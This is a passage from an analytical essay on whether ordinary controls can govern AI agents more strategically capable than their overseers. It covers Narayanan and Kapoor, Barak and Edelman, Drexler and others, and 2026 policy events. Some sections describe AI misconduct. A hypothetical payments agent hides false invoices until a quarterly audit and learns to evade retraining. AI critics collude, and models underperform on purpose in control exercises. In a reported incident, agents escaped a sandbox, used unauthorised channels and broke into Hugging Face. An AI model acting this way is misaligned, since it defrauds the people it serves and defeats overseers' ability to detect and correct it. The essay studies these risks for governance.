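Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They think people often underrate the condition about self-interest, and they illustrate it with *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, in which Phuong and colleagues (2024) tested how well language models could persuade people. In some of the tests, people lost nothing by giving in, because the researchers only asked whether they now believed a claim. In others they gave up a little, such as a £20 bonus that went to charity, and people often give to charity without any AI persuading them. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that these tests don't necessarily show whether AI could persuade people to do something dangerous. They could say the same about the charity donations in experiments that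 Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 462*, where AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans.

The AI Futures Project objects to this prediction on the same grounds as the other. It argues that someone who had only seen their own village could not have predicted people as charismatic as Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan, so the most persuasive people so far are a poor guide to what is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply about tools could apply here too, since a person with a good AI adviser might be harder to fool.

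For control, the bigger problem is probably the condition. If an agent gets an employee to approve a false invoice, the employee is spending the firm's money, gives up nothing at that moment, and thinks they are doing their job. On a strict reading, they have not knowingly acted against their own interest. The prediction would therefore still be true even if an agent were far better than any human at getting false invoices approved. A broader reading would include people who are deceived about what they stand to lose, such as scam victims. That would make the prediction more useful to an overseer, but also easier to refute.

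### Barak and Edelman on "3-dimensional chess"

Strategy includes long-range planning as well as forecasting and persuasion. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman address such planning in their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They accept that AI systems will surpass people in many fields, including hacking and marketing, and assume for the sake of argument that someone will build a powerful AI system with long-term goals. But they doubt that it would have a decisive advantage over people using AI systems with only short-term goals.

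Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if people can judge its product on its own merits, as with a piece of software or the design of a bridge. A long-term goal needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out, such as a plan to maximise a company's value over ten years. Their test case is a competition between two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other consisting entirely of AI. They don't expect the all-AI firm to have an insurmountable advantage.

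Barak and Edelman's main reason for expecting no strategic superiority is that the world is chaotic, in the loose sense that small differences now can lead to large differences later. Sophisticated weather models far outperform simple ones over a few days, but further ahead none does much better than the seasonal average. If small errors double every day, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately extends the useful forecast by only ten days, since ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Barak and Edelman expect elaborate plans with many possible moves and countermoves to run into the same difficulty, so an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

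Barak and Edelman also cite test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with about 1.2 for doctors. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

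This is weak evidence, because companies also choose leaders for their experience and contacts, and an entrance examination measures only some of the abilities that matter in a strategist. Comparing chief executives with each other in the same data even suggests the opposite, since those with 10 to 24 employees scored about 0.4 standard deviations above average and those with 25 to 249 scored about 0.6.

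The argument from chaos is better, but a good strategist doesn't have to foresee the distant future. It can collect money and allies that would be useful in almost any future, then plan again when circumstances change. If a firm grows 1% a month faster than a rival that started at the same size, it will be 3.3 times as large after ten years, even if it never plans beyond the end of the month. Many of the contests that matter for control are also short enough for skill to make a difference. The payments agent, for example, only has to get past a quarterly audit.

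Barak and Edelman can reply that people would have the most help from AI in short contests. The rival firm could buy the same short-term tools and grow just as fast, and defenders could use them to secure software against hackers. Their argument then depends mainly on AI helping the human side, and much less on chaos.

They are also sceptical about manipulation. They say anyone who has tried to get a bone from a dog or a toy from a child knows that being cleverer is of limited help. But parents do get toys back, often by offering something better, and an agent with a budget could do the same.

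Their argument also depends on the short-term tools staying short-term. Barak and Edelman expect a system trained on short, separate tasks to pursue each task without scheming across them, though they admit in a footnote that such training might produce long-term goals by accident. For example, if the firm finds in March that its agent hid a bad payment in January, and uses the case to retrain it, the agent might learn to stop hiding payments, or it might learn to hide only those that nobody will find by March, which requires it to look further ahead than before.

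Part of their case also depends on when they wrote it. In 2022 reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour, had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. They argued that it would struggle with long tasks because the training signal could shrink exponentially with the number of steps. If each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, for example, only about one attempt in 200 gets through 50 steps. This is an obstacle to training, and better methods might get round it by rewarding progress along the way.

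### When the person adds nothing

Both pairs of writers end up relying on people who use AI, but chess suggests that those people might contribute little. In the 1990s and 2000s a person working with a chess program could consistently beat a program playing alone. Barak and Edelman note that there seems to have been no major tournament for such teams since the release of AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess, presumably because the human would now be superfluous. Chess programs are still no better than people with chess programs, because a person can copy the program's moves, but no unaided person has a chance against a program.

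The same could happen with strategy. If people on one side get all their plans from an AI adviser and never improve on them, they are as capable as the adviser, and the claim about people with AI remains true. They still have authority over the adviser, since they can refuse its advice or switch it off. But they need to judge when to use that authority, and if they no longer understand the contest, they may have only the adviser's judgement to rely on.

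Barak and Edelman see this danger and distinguish an AI adviser from an AI chief executive. The adviser has to explain how each decision would improve something measurable, such as revenue or market share. The chief executive would follow a strategy as opaque as a queen sacrifice in chess that can be justified only by an enormous tree of possible replies. They doubt that sensible boards would trust such a system blindly. But if opaque strategies worked much better, boards that refused them would lose to competitors. Barak and Edelman answer that there is little or no evidence that such strategies would work better, which again relies on the argument from chaos.

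The adviser must also be loyal for its skill to help the person it advises. A disloyal adviser is a second opponent, which is why AI Futures Project objects to defending against AI with AI.

Barak and Edelman reply that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Undergraduates, for example, can learn quantum mechanics, which took humanity thousands of years to discover. This is a good reason to trust AI systems with tasks such as writing software that has to pass a test, but a much weaker reason to trust their long-term strategies, because Barak and Edelman define these as plans that nobody can assess with confidence in advance.

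Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that simpler, more reliable AI systems could oversee more capable but possibly unreliable ones. A program that compares every invoice with an order has no plans of its own, so it is unlikely to collude with the agent it checks. But it is also unlikely to help much if that agent corrupts the orders. The tools an overseer can most easily trust may be the ones that help least against a more strategically capable agent. The claim that people with AI will keep up therefore assumes that their AI will be both capable enough and trustworthy enough. Making it trustworthy enough is close to the alignment problem that ordinary controls were supposed to make less urgent.

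### How much can rest on the dismissal?

If AI agents will never out-strategise us, it makes no practical difference whether governing them by ordinary means depends on that. Similarly, a bridge that would collapse under a 1,000-tonne lorry doesn't need strengthening if no such lorry will ever exist.

If the only reason to expect ordinary controls to hold is that strategic superiority will not arise, those controls are only as reliable as that forecast. Barak and Edelman say they believe their claims are more likely to be true than false. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome, without giving probabilities, and they later wrote in AI as Normal Technology that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong. That is respectable confidence for a prediction about technology, but it would be very low for a safety system whose failure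 might be irreversible. Regulators, for example, require much more confidence in an airliner's safety before they license it.

The forecast also leaves out some of the skills that make up strategic capability. Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions cover forecasting and some kinds of persuasion, and Barak and Edelman's essay covers long-range planning. Neither shows that people are close to a limit in concealment, or in the kind of coordination possible among many copies of the same system. The payments firm had most reason to worry about concealment. AI tools might help the firm's auditors as much as they help the agent, but that depends on which tools the auditors have. Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely only on dismissing the premise. They also propose limiting the power of AI systems, however capable the systems become.

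## Deferring the question: govern present systems and change course later

Writers who defer the question can accept that ordinary governance depends on AI systems not out-strategising their overseers, because they need this to hold only for a while. But they also need somebody to notice when ordinary controls are about to stop working, early enough to do something about it.

### The case for waiting

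In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare their position with that of someone at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution. Such a person would have wasted their time trying to foresee electric power or the computer, but could sensibly have planned for life in an industrial economy. For example, a British minister in 1800 who foresaw crowded cities and dangerous factories might have planned drains and safety inspections.

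Rules that come too early can also do harm. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act, which the US Congress passed in 1992 to deal with home taping. The personal computer made the Act mostly obsolete almost at once. They also cite SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have covered only AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying one of the best systems of the time. The governor had vetoed the bill, but if it had become law, legislators would have needed to pass a new bill to change the $100 million threshold.

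Narayanan and Kapoor worry that early rules will fix the wrong categories in place. A law that treats all of insurance as "high-risk" puts software that reads scanned forms in the same class as software that refuses claims. A law that only distinguishes "fully automated" decisions from all others gives firms no reason to develop intermediate kinds of oversight. The second mistake would be particularly unfortunate, since everybody in this dispute wants better oversight.

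Waiting also lets regulators learn from events. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, American markets got new curbs, such as circuit breakers, that could be written without anyone having predicted the crash. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to gather evidence faster, for instance by paying for research into how criminals actually use AI and by requiring companies to report failures. They reject the main alternative, acting on an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, because forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither millions of past cases to draw on, as car insurers do, nor an exact model, as poker players do.

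All this makes a good case against detailed rules for systems that nobody understands yet. But the Industrial Revolution analogy supports less than it seems to. Failing to predict computers in 1800 was harmless because people could still regulate them in 1980. Critics of relying on ordinary precedent worry about a development that would itself prevent people from regulating it later.

Winter and Bullock offer a closer comparison, with nuclear weapons. They say detailed rules would probably have been foolish before anyone was developing such weapons, but that regulation becomes unquestionably necessary once a technology like that is under development. They therefore reject simply waiting. They think governments should avoid heavy rules for now but spend almost without limit on preparing, through reporting requirements, audits, whistleblower protections and expert staff. Recruiting experts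 and setting up secure testing takes years, so Winter and Bullock expect governments that start only when the risks are unmistakable to be too late to respond proportionately.

Some of this preparation would take very little effort. Winter and Bullock estimate that under one reporting rule, which the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned, about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months. Preparing while waiting is probably the best version of deferral, because it makes use of the delay.

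### Narayanan and Kapoor's horizon

Narayanan and Kapoor plan for a world in which AI is far more advanced than it is today, people and organisations are still mostly in control, and more and more human work consists of controlling AI. They expect the big economic and social effects to take decades. They don't try to predict what comes after that world, and say people will be better able to prepare for it once they are living in that world.

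They say they stop there because they reject "fast takeoff", the idea that AI could improve so suddenly that institutions have no time to adapt. Deferral therefore also relies on a prediction, though a more modest one than the claim that superior systems will never exist. The plan's horizon is a level of technology, not a date, so if AI systems reached that level in five years, the plan would last only five years.

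For the period up to the horizon, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb harm and recover. They take the idea from Marchant and Stevens, who compare it with risk analysis, precaution and liability. Risk analysis and precaution suit AI badly, they argue, because it is so hard to identify the risks before people start using a system. Liability does better, but courts may struggle to establish what caused a harm. Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups:

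- protecting the foundations of democracy in general, including a free press and fair labour markets;
- building the knowledge and institutions that good policy needs, through research funding, transparency rules, technical expertise in government and international cooperation;
- measures specific to AI that help however it develops, such as early warning systems, defences against known risks, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers;
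- spreading AI and its oversight widely, through open model releases, competition between developers, access to AI for defenders, and several regulators instead of one.

Narayanan and Kapoor call most of their proposed policies "no regret", meaning that they help whatever AI turns out to be. The exceptions are policies for spreading AI widely, such as open models, competition and multiple regulators. These would help if AI is normal technology, but Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They still recommend that governments pursue these policies cautiously "for now", while becoming better prepared to change course.

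Narayanan and Kapoor accept this risk because they think concentration is dangerous too. They cite the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s as the classic case of what happens when too many people depend on the same software. If most applications ran on one company's model, a single flaw could affect all of them. If only a few companies had powerful models, only their own researchers could study those models closely. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that governments could limit the technology to a few organisations, since many already have the knowledge needed to build it.

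These are serious arguments, but some of the policies are much easier to undo than others. A government can merge its regulators or change its competition rules in a few years, but it can't recall an open-weight model, one whose internal parameters the developer has published, once thousands of people have downloaded it. The damage is limited because a published model falls behind newer ones, though its users can retrain it and give it better tools. A cautious government might therefore allow the release of models well below the level that worries it, but it would need some idea of where that level is.

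### What both sides say about strong AGI

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence. Nicholas Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft. The statement uses "strong AGI" for AI systems that can learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate with one another at least as well as the best humans. Such systems could do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply.

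Both sides agree that AI is broadly a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that if people develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, "things would not be normal at all". Narayanan and Kapoor say that their view in that case "has failed and/or is no longer useful". They think their framework could still help along a more gradual path to strong AGI, but that people can't reasonably foresee and plan for the end of that path.

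Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that strong AGI will come quickly. They think developers can't build it in a laboratory and would need feedback from the real world, which limits the pace. The *AI 2027* team thinks it will more likely than not arrive within the decade. When they signed the statement, their median dates were 2030, 2033 and 2035. They add that AI might stop being normal somewhat before then.

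Narayanan and Kapoor seem to concede earlier than the dependence claim requires. An AI system that coordinates as well as the best humans is not necessarily superior to overseers who have good AI tools. However, "AI as normal technology" is a prediction about AI as well as advice about how to treat it. The early arrival of strong AGI would refute the prediction without settling whether permissions and audits would still work, which "and/or" leaves open.

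The two sides disagree more plainly about control, though both say people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and shouldn't give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor think methods other than alignment will help to manage AI. *AI 2027* agrees for weaker systems but expects those methods to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, which is very close to saying that governing AI agents by ordinary means depends on their never out-strategising us.

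For the next few years, though, they want many of the same policies. They all support independent audits, more expertise in government and protection for whistleblowers. None of them would let current AI systems run data centres or nuclear weapons autonomously. They also agree that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, although Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data and other obstacles to hold it back.

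AI Futures Project still objects to the thesis that people shouldn't prepare for risks that aren't immediate enough. That thesis is a slightly harsh summary of Narayanan and Kapoor, since they recommend early warning systems and government expertise, which are preparations. But most of their resilience policies prepare a society for shocks in general, and it isn't obvious that a society that recovers well from shocks could recover from an agent working to prevent its recovery.

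### Rules that wait for a trigger

Deferral becomes more precise if people write down in advance what would make them change course. Winter and Bullock recommend "if-then commitments", rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs. The payments firm could commit to cutting its agent's spending limit from $5,000 to $500 if the agent ever gets a false invoice past the second AI system in a test. The lower limit would stay in place until the firm fixed the screening. The rule places little burden on the firm until something triggers it, and nobody has to argue about the right response in the middle of a crisis.

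Several AI developers have rules like this in their safety frameworks. They test new models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking. If a model crosses a threshold, the company is supposed to add safeguards, restrict the release or stop. In 2026, several of these commitments came under pressure.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that in February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is partly reasonable, because a pause by one company may achieve little if its rivals carry on. But the pledge no longer applies in a close race, when a company is most tempted to neglect safety.

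OpenAI's thresholds did lead to stricter measures. In February, OpenAI treated a newly launched model as "High" in cyber capability for the first time. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the higher "Critical" level (*Path to Astra*, 2026), and it began the release two days later. Only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Crossing the threshold therefore limited who could use the most dangerous abilities but barely delayed the release of the rest of the model.

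Later that month, OpenAI went further and shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is good evidence that a leading developer will sometimes hold back a finished product. However, OpenAI's reason was the model's behaviour, not its capability. Keeping a model from the public also only helps with harm that begins after release, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in an evaluation.

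None of these thresholds measures strategic superiority, because the tests leave out the overseers. A better trigger might come from exercises in which a model tries to get past the controls its overseers use. Even then, the result would apply only to those overseers, and a model that knew it was in an exercise might do badly on purpose.

### The White House accord

The US government has also deferred. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes its four layers of oversight: each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Banks and manufacturers use similar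 arrangements.

The accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no federal agency to supervise it. It doesn't set out who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor should test or whether anyone will publish the results. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares the accord with agreements negotiated by CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investment for national security threats. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the accord, the signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, two words that a CFIUS lawyer would have struck out.

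Despite its title, the accord has little to do with superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. On the same day, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Trump ordered the executive branch to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". In official American usage, the term presumably now covers even simple systems such as spam filters, so it can no longer serve as a threshold.

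The pledge's signatories write that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but they defer doing so without saying what would make it sensible. The pledge also leaves out the slower pace that some of the same companies had called for two weeks earlier, as the AI critic Gary Marcus points out in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*.

The accord has become more definite since October. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the White House announced dates for some of the steps. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. Outsiders can now check whether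 the companies meet these dates, but the accord still has no penalty for missing them.

Binding rules may follow by other routes. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring say includes independent third-party evaluation and many of the accord's other principles. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that a federal task force is considering how to use existing liability law against AI companies that do wrong, and that the Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into several AI companies.

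### A warning, time to act and a way back

Deferral is safe only if people see a warning before AI systems surpass their overseers, have time to act on it, and can still reverse the choices they made while waiting. The Flash Crash met all three conditions. The crash was public, regulators had time to write new rules before anything worse happened, and share prices recovered most of their losses the same afternoon.

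In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor describe plans to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early warning system. It would help researchers identify when agents have crossed capability thresholds for transformative real-world effects. They stress that it would measure present capabilities and make no predictions.

Such a system would be useful, but it would have trouble with the capability that matters most here. An agent that is good at concealment can hide how good it is, and Carlsmith expects fewer visible failures as systems get better at predicting which attempts people would catch. A developer could also keep its most capable systems secret. Even when people see a warning, they may disagree about what it means. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we won't necessarily know whether anyone has built AGI, even afterwards. They also say a new breakthrough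 shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they expect the effects to be slow even if capabilities improve rapidly. Their position is consistent, but it rules out treating a breakthrough as a sign that it is time to change course, though it is one of the more obvious ones.

Some critics think the warnings have already come. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". A prohibition would remove the need to wait for a warning, but it would bring back the problems of writing rules for something that doesn't exist yet, including how to define it.

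Even a clear warning helps only if people can act in time. In July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring safety audits of AI developers, but the audits start in 2028, at least about 18 months later. By then AI systems will probably be able to carry out much longer tasks. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic estimates that an AI system's task horizon, the length of task it can complete reliably enough to pass a fixed standard, doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, horizons would double 4.5 times in 18 months, growing about 22-fold. If agents could manage one-hour tasks when the governor signed the law, their successors could manage tasks that take nearly three working days when the audits began. If horizons doubled every seven months instead, they would grow about sixfold.

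This illustrates how rules can lag behind the systems they apply to, but it does not predict when agents will be able to out-strategise people. An agent that can work for three days may still be unable to outwit anyone, the trend could slow, and auditors will also have better AI tools by 2028. Auditors can also update their tests without waiting for a new law.

The lag gets longer if governments wait for a warning before they start. Suppose they take six months to agree that the warning is real, a year to pass a law and another 18 months to put it into effect. That is three years, or nine doublings at the faster rate, so horizons would grow 512-fold. If the law already existed, with a trigger in it and auditors already trained, only the first six months would remain, and horizons would grow less than threefold. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why Winter and Bullock emphasise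 preparing early. The White House accord's minimum standards are due about four months after the signing, or roughly one doubling, but nobody can enforce them.

The need for reversibility applies to everyday use of AI as well as to open models. Suppose the payments firm lets its accounts staff go because the agent does their work. Five years later the firm receives a warning and wants to take away the agent's permissions. It still has the legal right and technical means, but nobody left at the firm knows how to pay the suppliers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to adopt AI slowly, which gives people more time to notice problems. But slow adoption can also lead to deep dependence. They point out that air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, despite the enormous costs, because institutions are so hard to reform. They use this to show how slowly new technology is adopted,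 but it also suggests that a society might be slow to get rid of technology it had come to rely on.

A firm could protect itself by keeping a few people who can still do the accounts by hand and having them do so for a week every year. That would cost money, and its competitors might not bother.

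## Conceding capability and limiting power

If ordinary controls kept working after AI systems became more capable than their overseers, nobody would need to spot when that happened. Some writers expect these controls to keep working, even against AI systems far more capable than people. Their view allows AI progress to continue, but it depends on something that will restrain a cleverer system.

### From capability to power

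In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the worry into two steps. Growing capability gives AI systems more power, and that power leads to people losing control. Since Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to keep rising, they have to prevent one of these steps. In their account, people who worry about superintelligence expect a capable enough system to gain power whatever anyone does, so they work on alignment in the hope that a powerful system will be safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop the system from gaining the power.

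They doubt that alignment can prevent harm, partly because whether an action is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. A model that writes a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud, because only the fraudster's own software connects the email to the list of victims and the stolen passwords. A model that had much more information about its users could distinguish them better, but it would then hold far more private data than its task requires. That would violate the principle of least privilege and expose the additional data to theft.

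Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences to be "downstream", where an attack would do its damage. Downstream defences against fraudulent emails include spam filters, browser warnings and staff training. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same defences to help against a misaligned AI system. A bank that checks that the account name matches the supplier's will stop a false payment whether a thief, a careless clerk or the firm's own AI agent initiated it.

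They have little faith in making a person approve every action. They argue that either the person will end up approving actions without scrutiny, or the firm will lose to a less careful competitor. They prefer monitoring that calls someone in when a system behaves unexpectedly, and fail-safes, which put a system into a safe state when it malfunctions. In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they write that control without alignment is possible, needs no scientific breakthrough and "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

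### How far a limit protects

Suppose the firm's bank lets the payments agent make 20 payments a day of up to $5,000 each. The bank enforces both limits on its own computers, so the agent cannot steal more than $100,000 a day, however well it plans. If the firm notices within five working days, it loses at most $500,000. If the agent hides the theft until the quarterly audit, about 63 working days later, the loss could reach $6.3 million.

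The firm can enforce the daily limit without out-thinking the agent, but how quickly it detects a theft depends on out-thinking the agent. The firm could limit its losses by keeping only $300,000 in the account and having an employee check the records before adding more. The agent could then steal at most $300,000 before the check. Any further losses would depend on whether the employee noticed anything wrong.

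Some limits don't depend on an overseer. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that new knowledge often requires experiments on people or organisations, from drug trials to economic policy. AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours, whereas self-driving cars took over two decades because developers could only expand road testing as fast as safety allowed. A more capable AI system might design better drugs and need fewer trials, but it would still need five years to measure patients' five-year survival.

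Slow adoption protects people in a different way, because a system has little power while few organisations use it. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. An agent that had escaped its permissions wouldn't have to wait either. So the obstacles that slow AI's effects on the economy may do little to stop a system that is already breaking the rules.

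Narayanan and Kapoor also call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", and note that developers can examine the inside of an AI system, which no employer can do with a clerk. They add that the value of this advantage depends on the system's design and on progress in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. This is a large condition, because if developers can't yet read a system's plans reliably, they have to judge it by its behaviour, as an employer does.

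### The precedent of bug-finding tools

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of this picture but doubts that it covers AI's dangers. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he praises Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and agrees that the economic evidence so far fits it. He also grants that earlier technologies set off contests between attack and defence, such as locks against lockpicks, without destroying the world. But cars, he writes, "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses", and he argues that if AI starts to build better AI, it will be improving itself in a way that has no precedent.

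Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026, again for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They report Thompson's further argument that AI produces risks its developers don't know about, and that this justifies extraordinary rules on what companies may sell. Their main counterexample is software that finds security flaws. A "fuzzer" feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what makes it crash. A "symbolic execution engine" treats the inputs as unknowns, as in algebra, and works out which ones would reach each part of the program.

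These tools have been "superhuman" for years, in that they find flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone can download them, yet governments did not need extraordinary powers to deal with them. Defenders had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems, so they could find and fix flaws first. Kapoor and Narayanan say that language models bring real improvements, but that machines were already far better than unaided people at this work.

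They admit that the transition was painful. Attackers briefly had the advantage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They think AI might give attackers the advantage again, with schools, hospitals and power grids especially exposed. They propose paying for better defences, for example by rewarding people who report flaws in hospital systems, as technology companies already do for their own products. They think restricting access to the best models might help for a while, but published models are only months behind.

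This is good evidence that a society can absorb superhuman skill at a task, but much weaker evidence about superhuman strategy. A fuzzer doesn't choose its targets, hide its results from the person running it or change its approach when someone fixes a flaw. People supplied the strategy on both sides. Thompson's objection is strongest here, because an AI agent could supply the strategy as well as the skill.

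The precedent also relied on defenders being able to use the best tools. After the July break-in, Hugging Face tried to use frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but safety guardrails meant to keep a dangerous capability from attackers blocked it, according to AEI's *An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and broke into another company*.

### Drexler's services without lasting aims

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, would limit the aims of AI systems as well as their access. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he argues that people could get everything they want from superhuman AI through services that each do a bounded task, so nobody would need to build a single agent with lasting aims of its own.

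Drexler's favourite example is translation. A system might know more history, chemistry and psychology than any human translator and use all of it to translate a text. Once it has translated a sentence, it has nothing left to achieve, so money and computing power would be of no use to it. Drexler uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to counter the argument that agents will seek power. Superhuman ability can go with a small, short-term goal, and the argument about seeking power applies mainly to goals that concern the future.

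He also expects efficiency to work in people's favour. A translation system that spent computing time planning for next year would cost more to run than one that didn't, so developers who select for speed and cost would tend to remove the planning. This seems plausible for translation, but less so for tasks where planning ahead improves the result, which include many of the tasks people give to agents.

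On Drexler's model, the payments firm would use several separate services instead of a single payments agent. One would read invoices, another would match them to orders, a third would look for fraud, and a fourth would list the payments for an employee to approve. If the firm wanted a better invoice reader, a separate development service would build it, rather than the reader rebuilding itself, and the firm could test the finished version before using it.

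People would also keep the strategic decisions. Drexler accepts that speed can force them to hand over tactical ones, as in missile defence or high-frequency trading, but strategy usually allows more time. American planners, for example, have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, even though it provides for a very fast counterstrike. He also argues that a system that can make excellent decisions can instead suggest excellent options and let a person choose between them.

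### Getting AI systems to check one another

Drexler wants AI systems to criticise one another's answers because he doesn't assume that each service is trustworthy. Much of his case depends on the systems not colluding. He expects collusion to be easiest among a few similar systems that share a history, deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do. So he would use many systems with different training, information and objectives. Each would start every problem with no memory of earlier ones, so it couldn't reward another system for past cooperation.

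A deception that works only if every critic stays silent is fragile under these conditions. If each of ten critics independently has a 30% chance of exposing a false answer, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.7¹⁰, or just under 3%. If the ten are copies that always react alike, that chance is 70%. Most of the protection comes from the critics' independence, as it does with the four safeguards between an agent and a fraudulent payment.

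Two models trained on much the same text might both fail to recognise a new kind of forged invoice, even if they weren't conspiring. Buying the second model from a different company would help only if it made different mistakes, and the firm would have to test for that.

Having many agents doesn't guarantee that they act independently either. Drexler lists large numbers among the conditions that make collusion harder, but hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a single research model and says the models communicated through unauthorised channels. Drexler's design assumes that the systems are diverse and that communication between them is controlled. OpenAI's evaluation had too little of either to prevent the attack.

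Four years after his report, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler wrote that his model still fitted quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. He is partly right, because a language model that receives a text, returns a text and stops is a lot like one of his services. But companies turn such models into agents by adding memory, tools and a goal that lasts for hours or days. Whether the task is bounded now depends largely on whoever sets up the system.

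It can also change while the system is running. Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, criticised OpenAI for relying on a judgement of the model's intent made at the start of the test. He told Ramesh (2026), in *When the sandbox won't hold*, that a long-running task can acquire new capabilities along the way, and that each change should prompt a review of its tools and whether it should continue. The firm therefore has to keep paying for people or another AI system to keep the service bounded.

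Drexler's model also leaves out a kind of agent that plenty of owners would want, one they could tell to make money for the next five years with no further instructions. Drexler warns that autonomous corporations pursuing unlimited profit could create enormous risks, and he accepts that advanced AI services could build such agents for anyone who asked. He replies that defenders would by then have superhuman advice and security services, with far greater resources than any rogue agent. That reply relies on the agent facing opponents at least as strong as it is, and no longer on its tasks being bounded.

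### Surviving a hostile superintelligence

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Boaz Barak (2025) claims that humanity could survive a superintelligence that was not aligned with it. He compares it to North Korea, which is thought to have more than 50 nuclear bombs, each at least as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. A state with those weapons might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but North Korea is poor and isolated today because other states are stronger. Barak concludes that the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its relative power, and he says that a lone superintelligence bent on destroying humanity would succeed.

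He treats computing power as a rough measure of intelligence and asks how much goes to attackers and how much to defenders. Suppose defenders have 100 units and attackers have 5. If better AI doubles what defenders can do with each unit and triples what attackers can do, the totals become 200 and 15. The attackers have gained relative to the defenders, but the defenders are still about 13 times as strong.

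The totals don't show that attackers can choose where to strike. If the defenders have spread their 200 units evenly over 50 targets, each target has 4, and attackers who concentrate all 15 of their units on one target will probably win. If they tried to overwhelm all 50 at once, they would have only 0.3 units for each. So a favourable balance protects a whole society much better than it protects any one firm or hospital. Barak's claim is about the survival of humanity, and he expects the resources needed for an attack to rise faster than its size, so the example broadly supports his claim.

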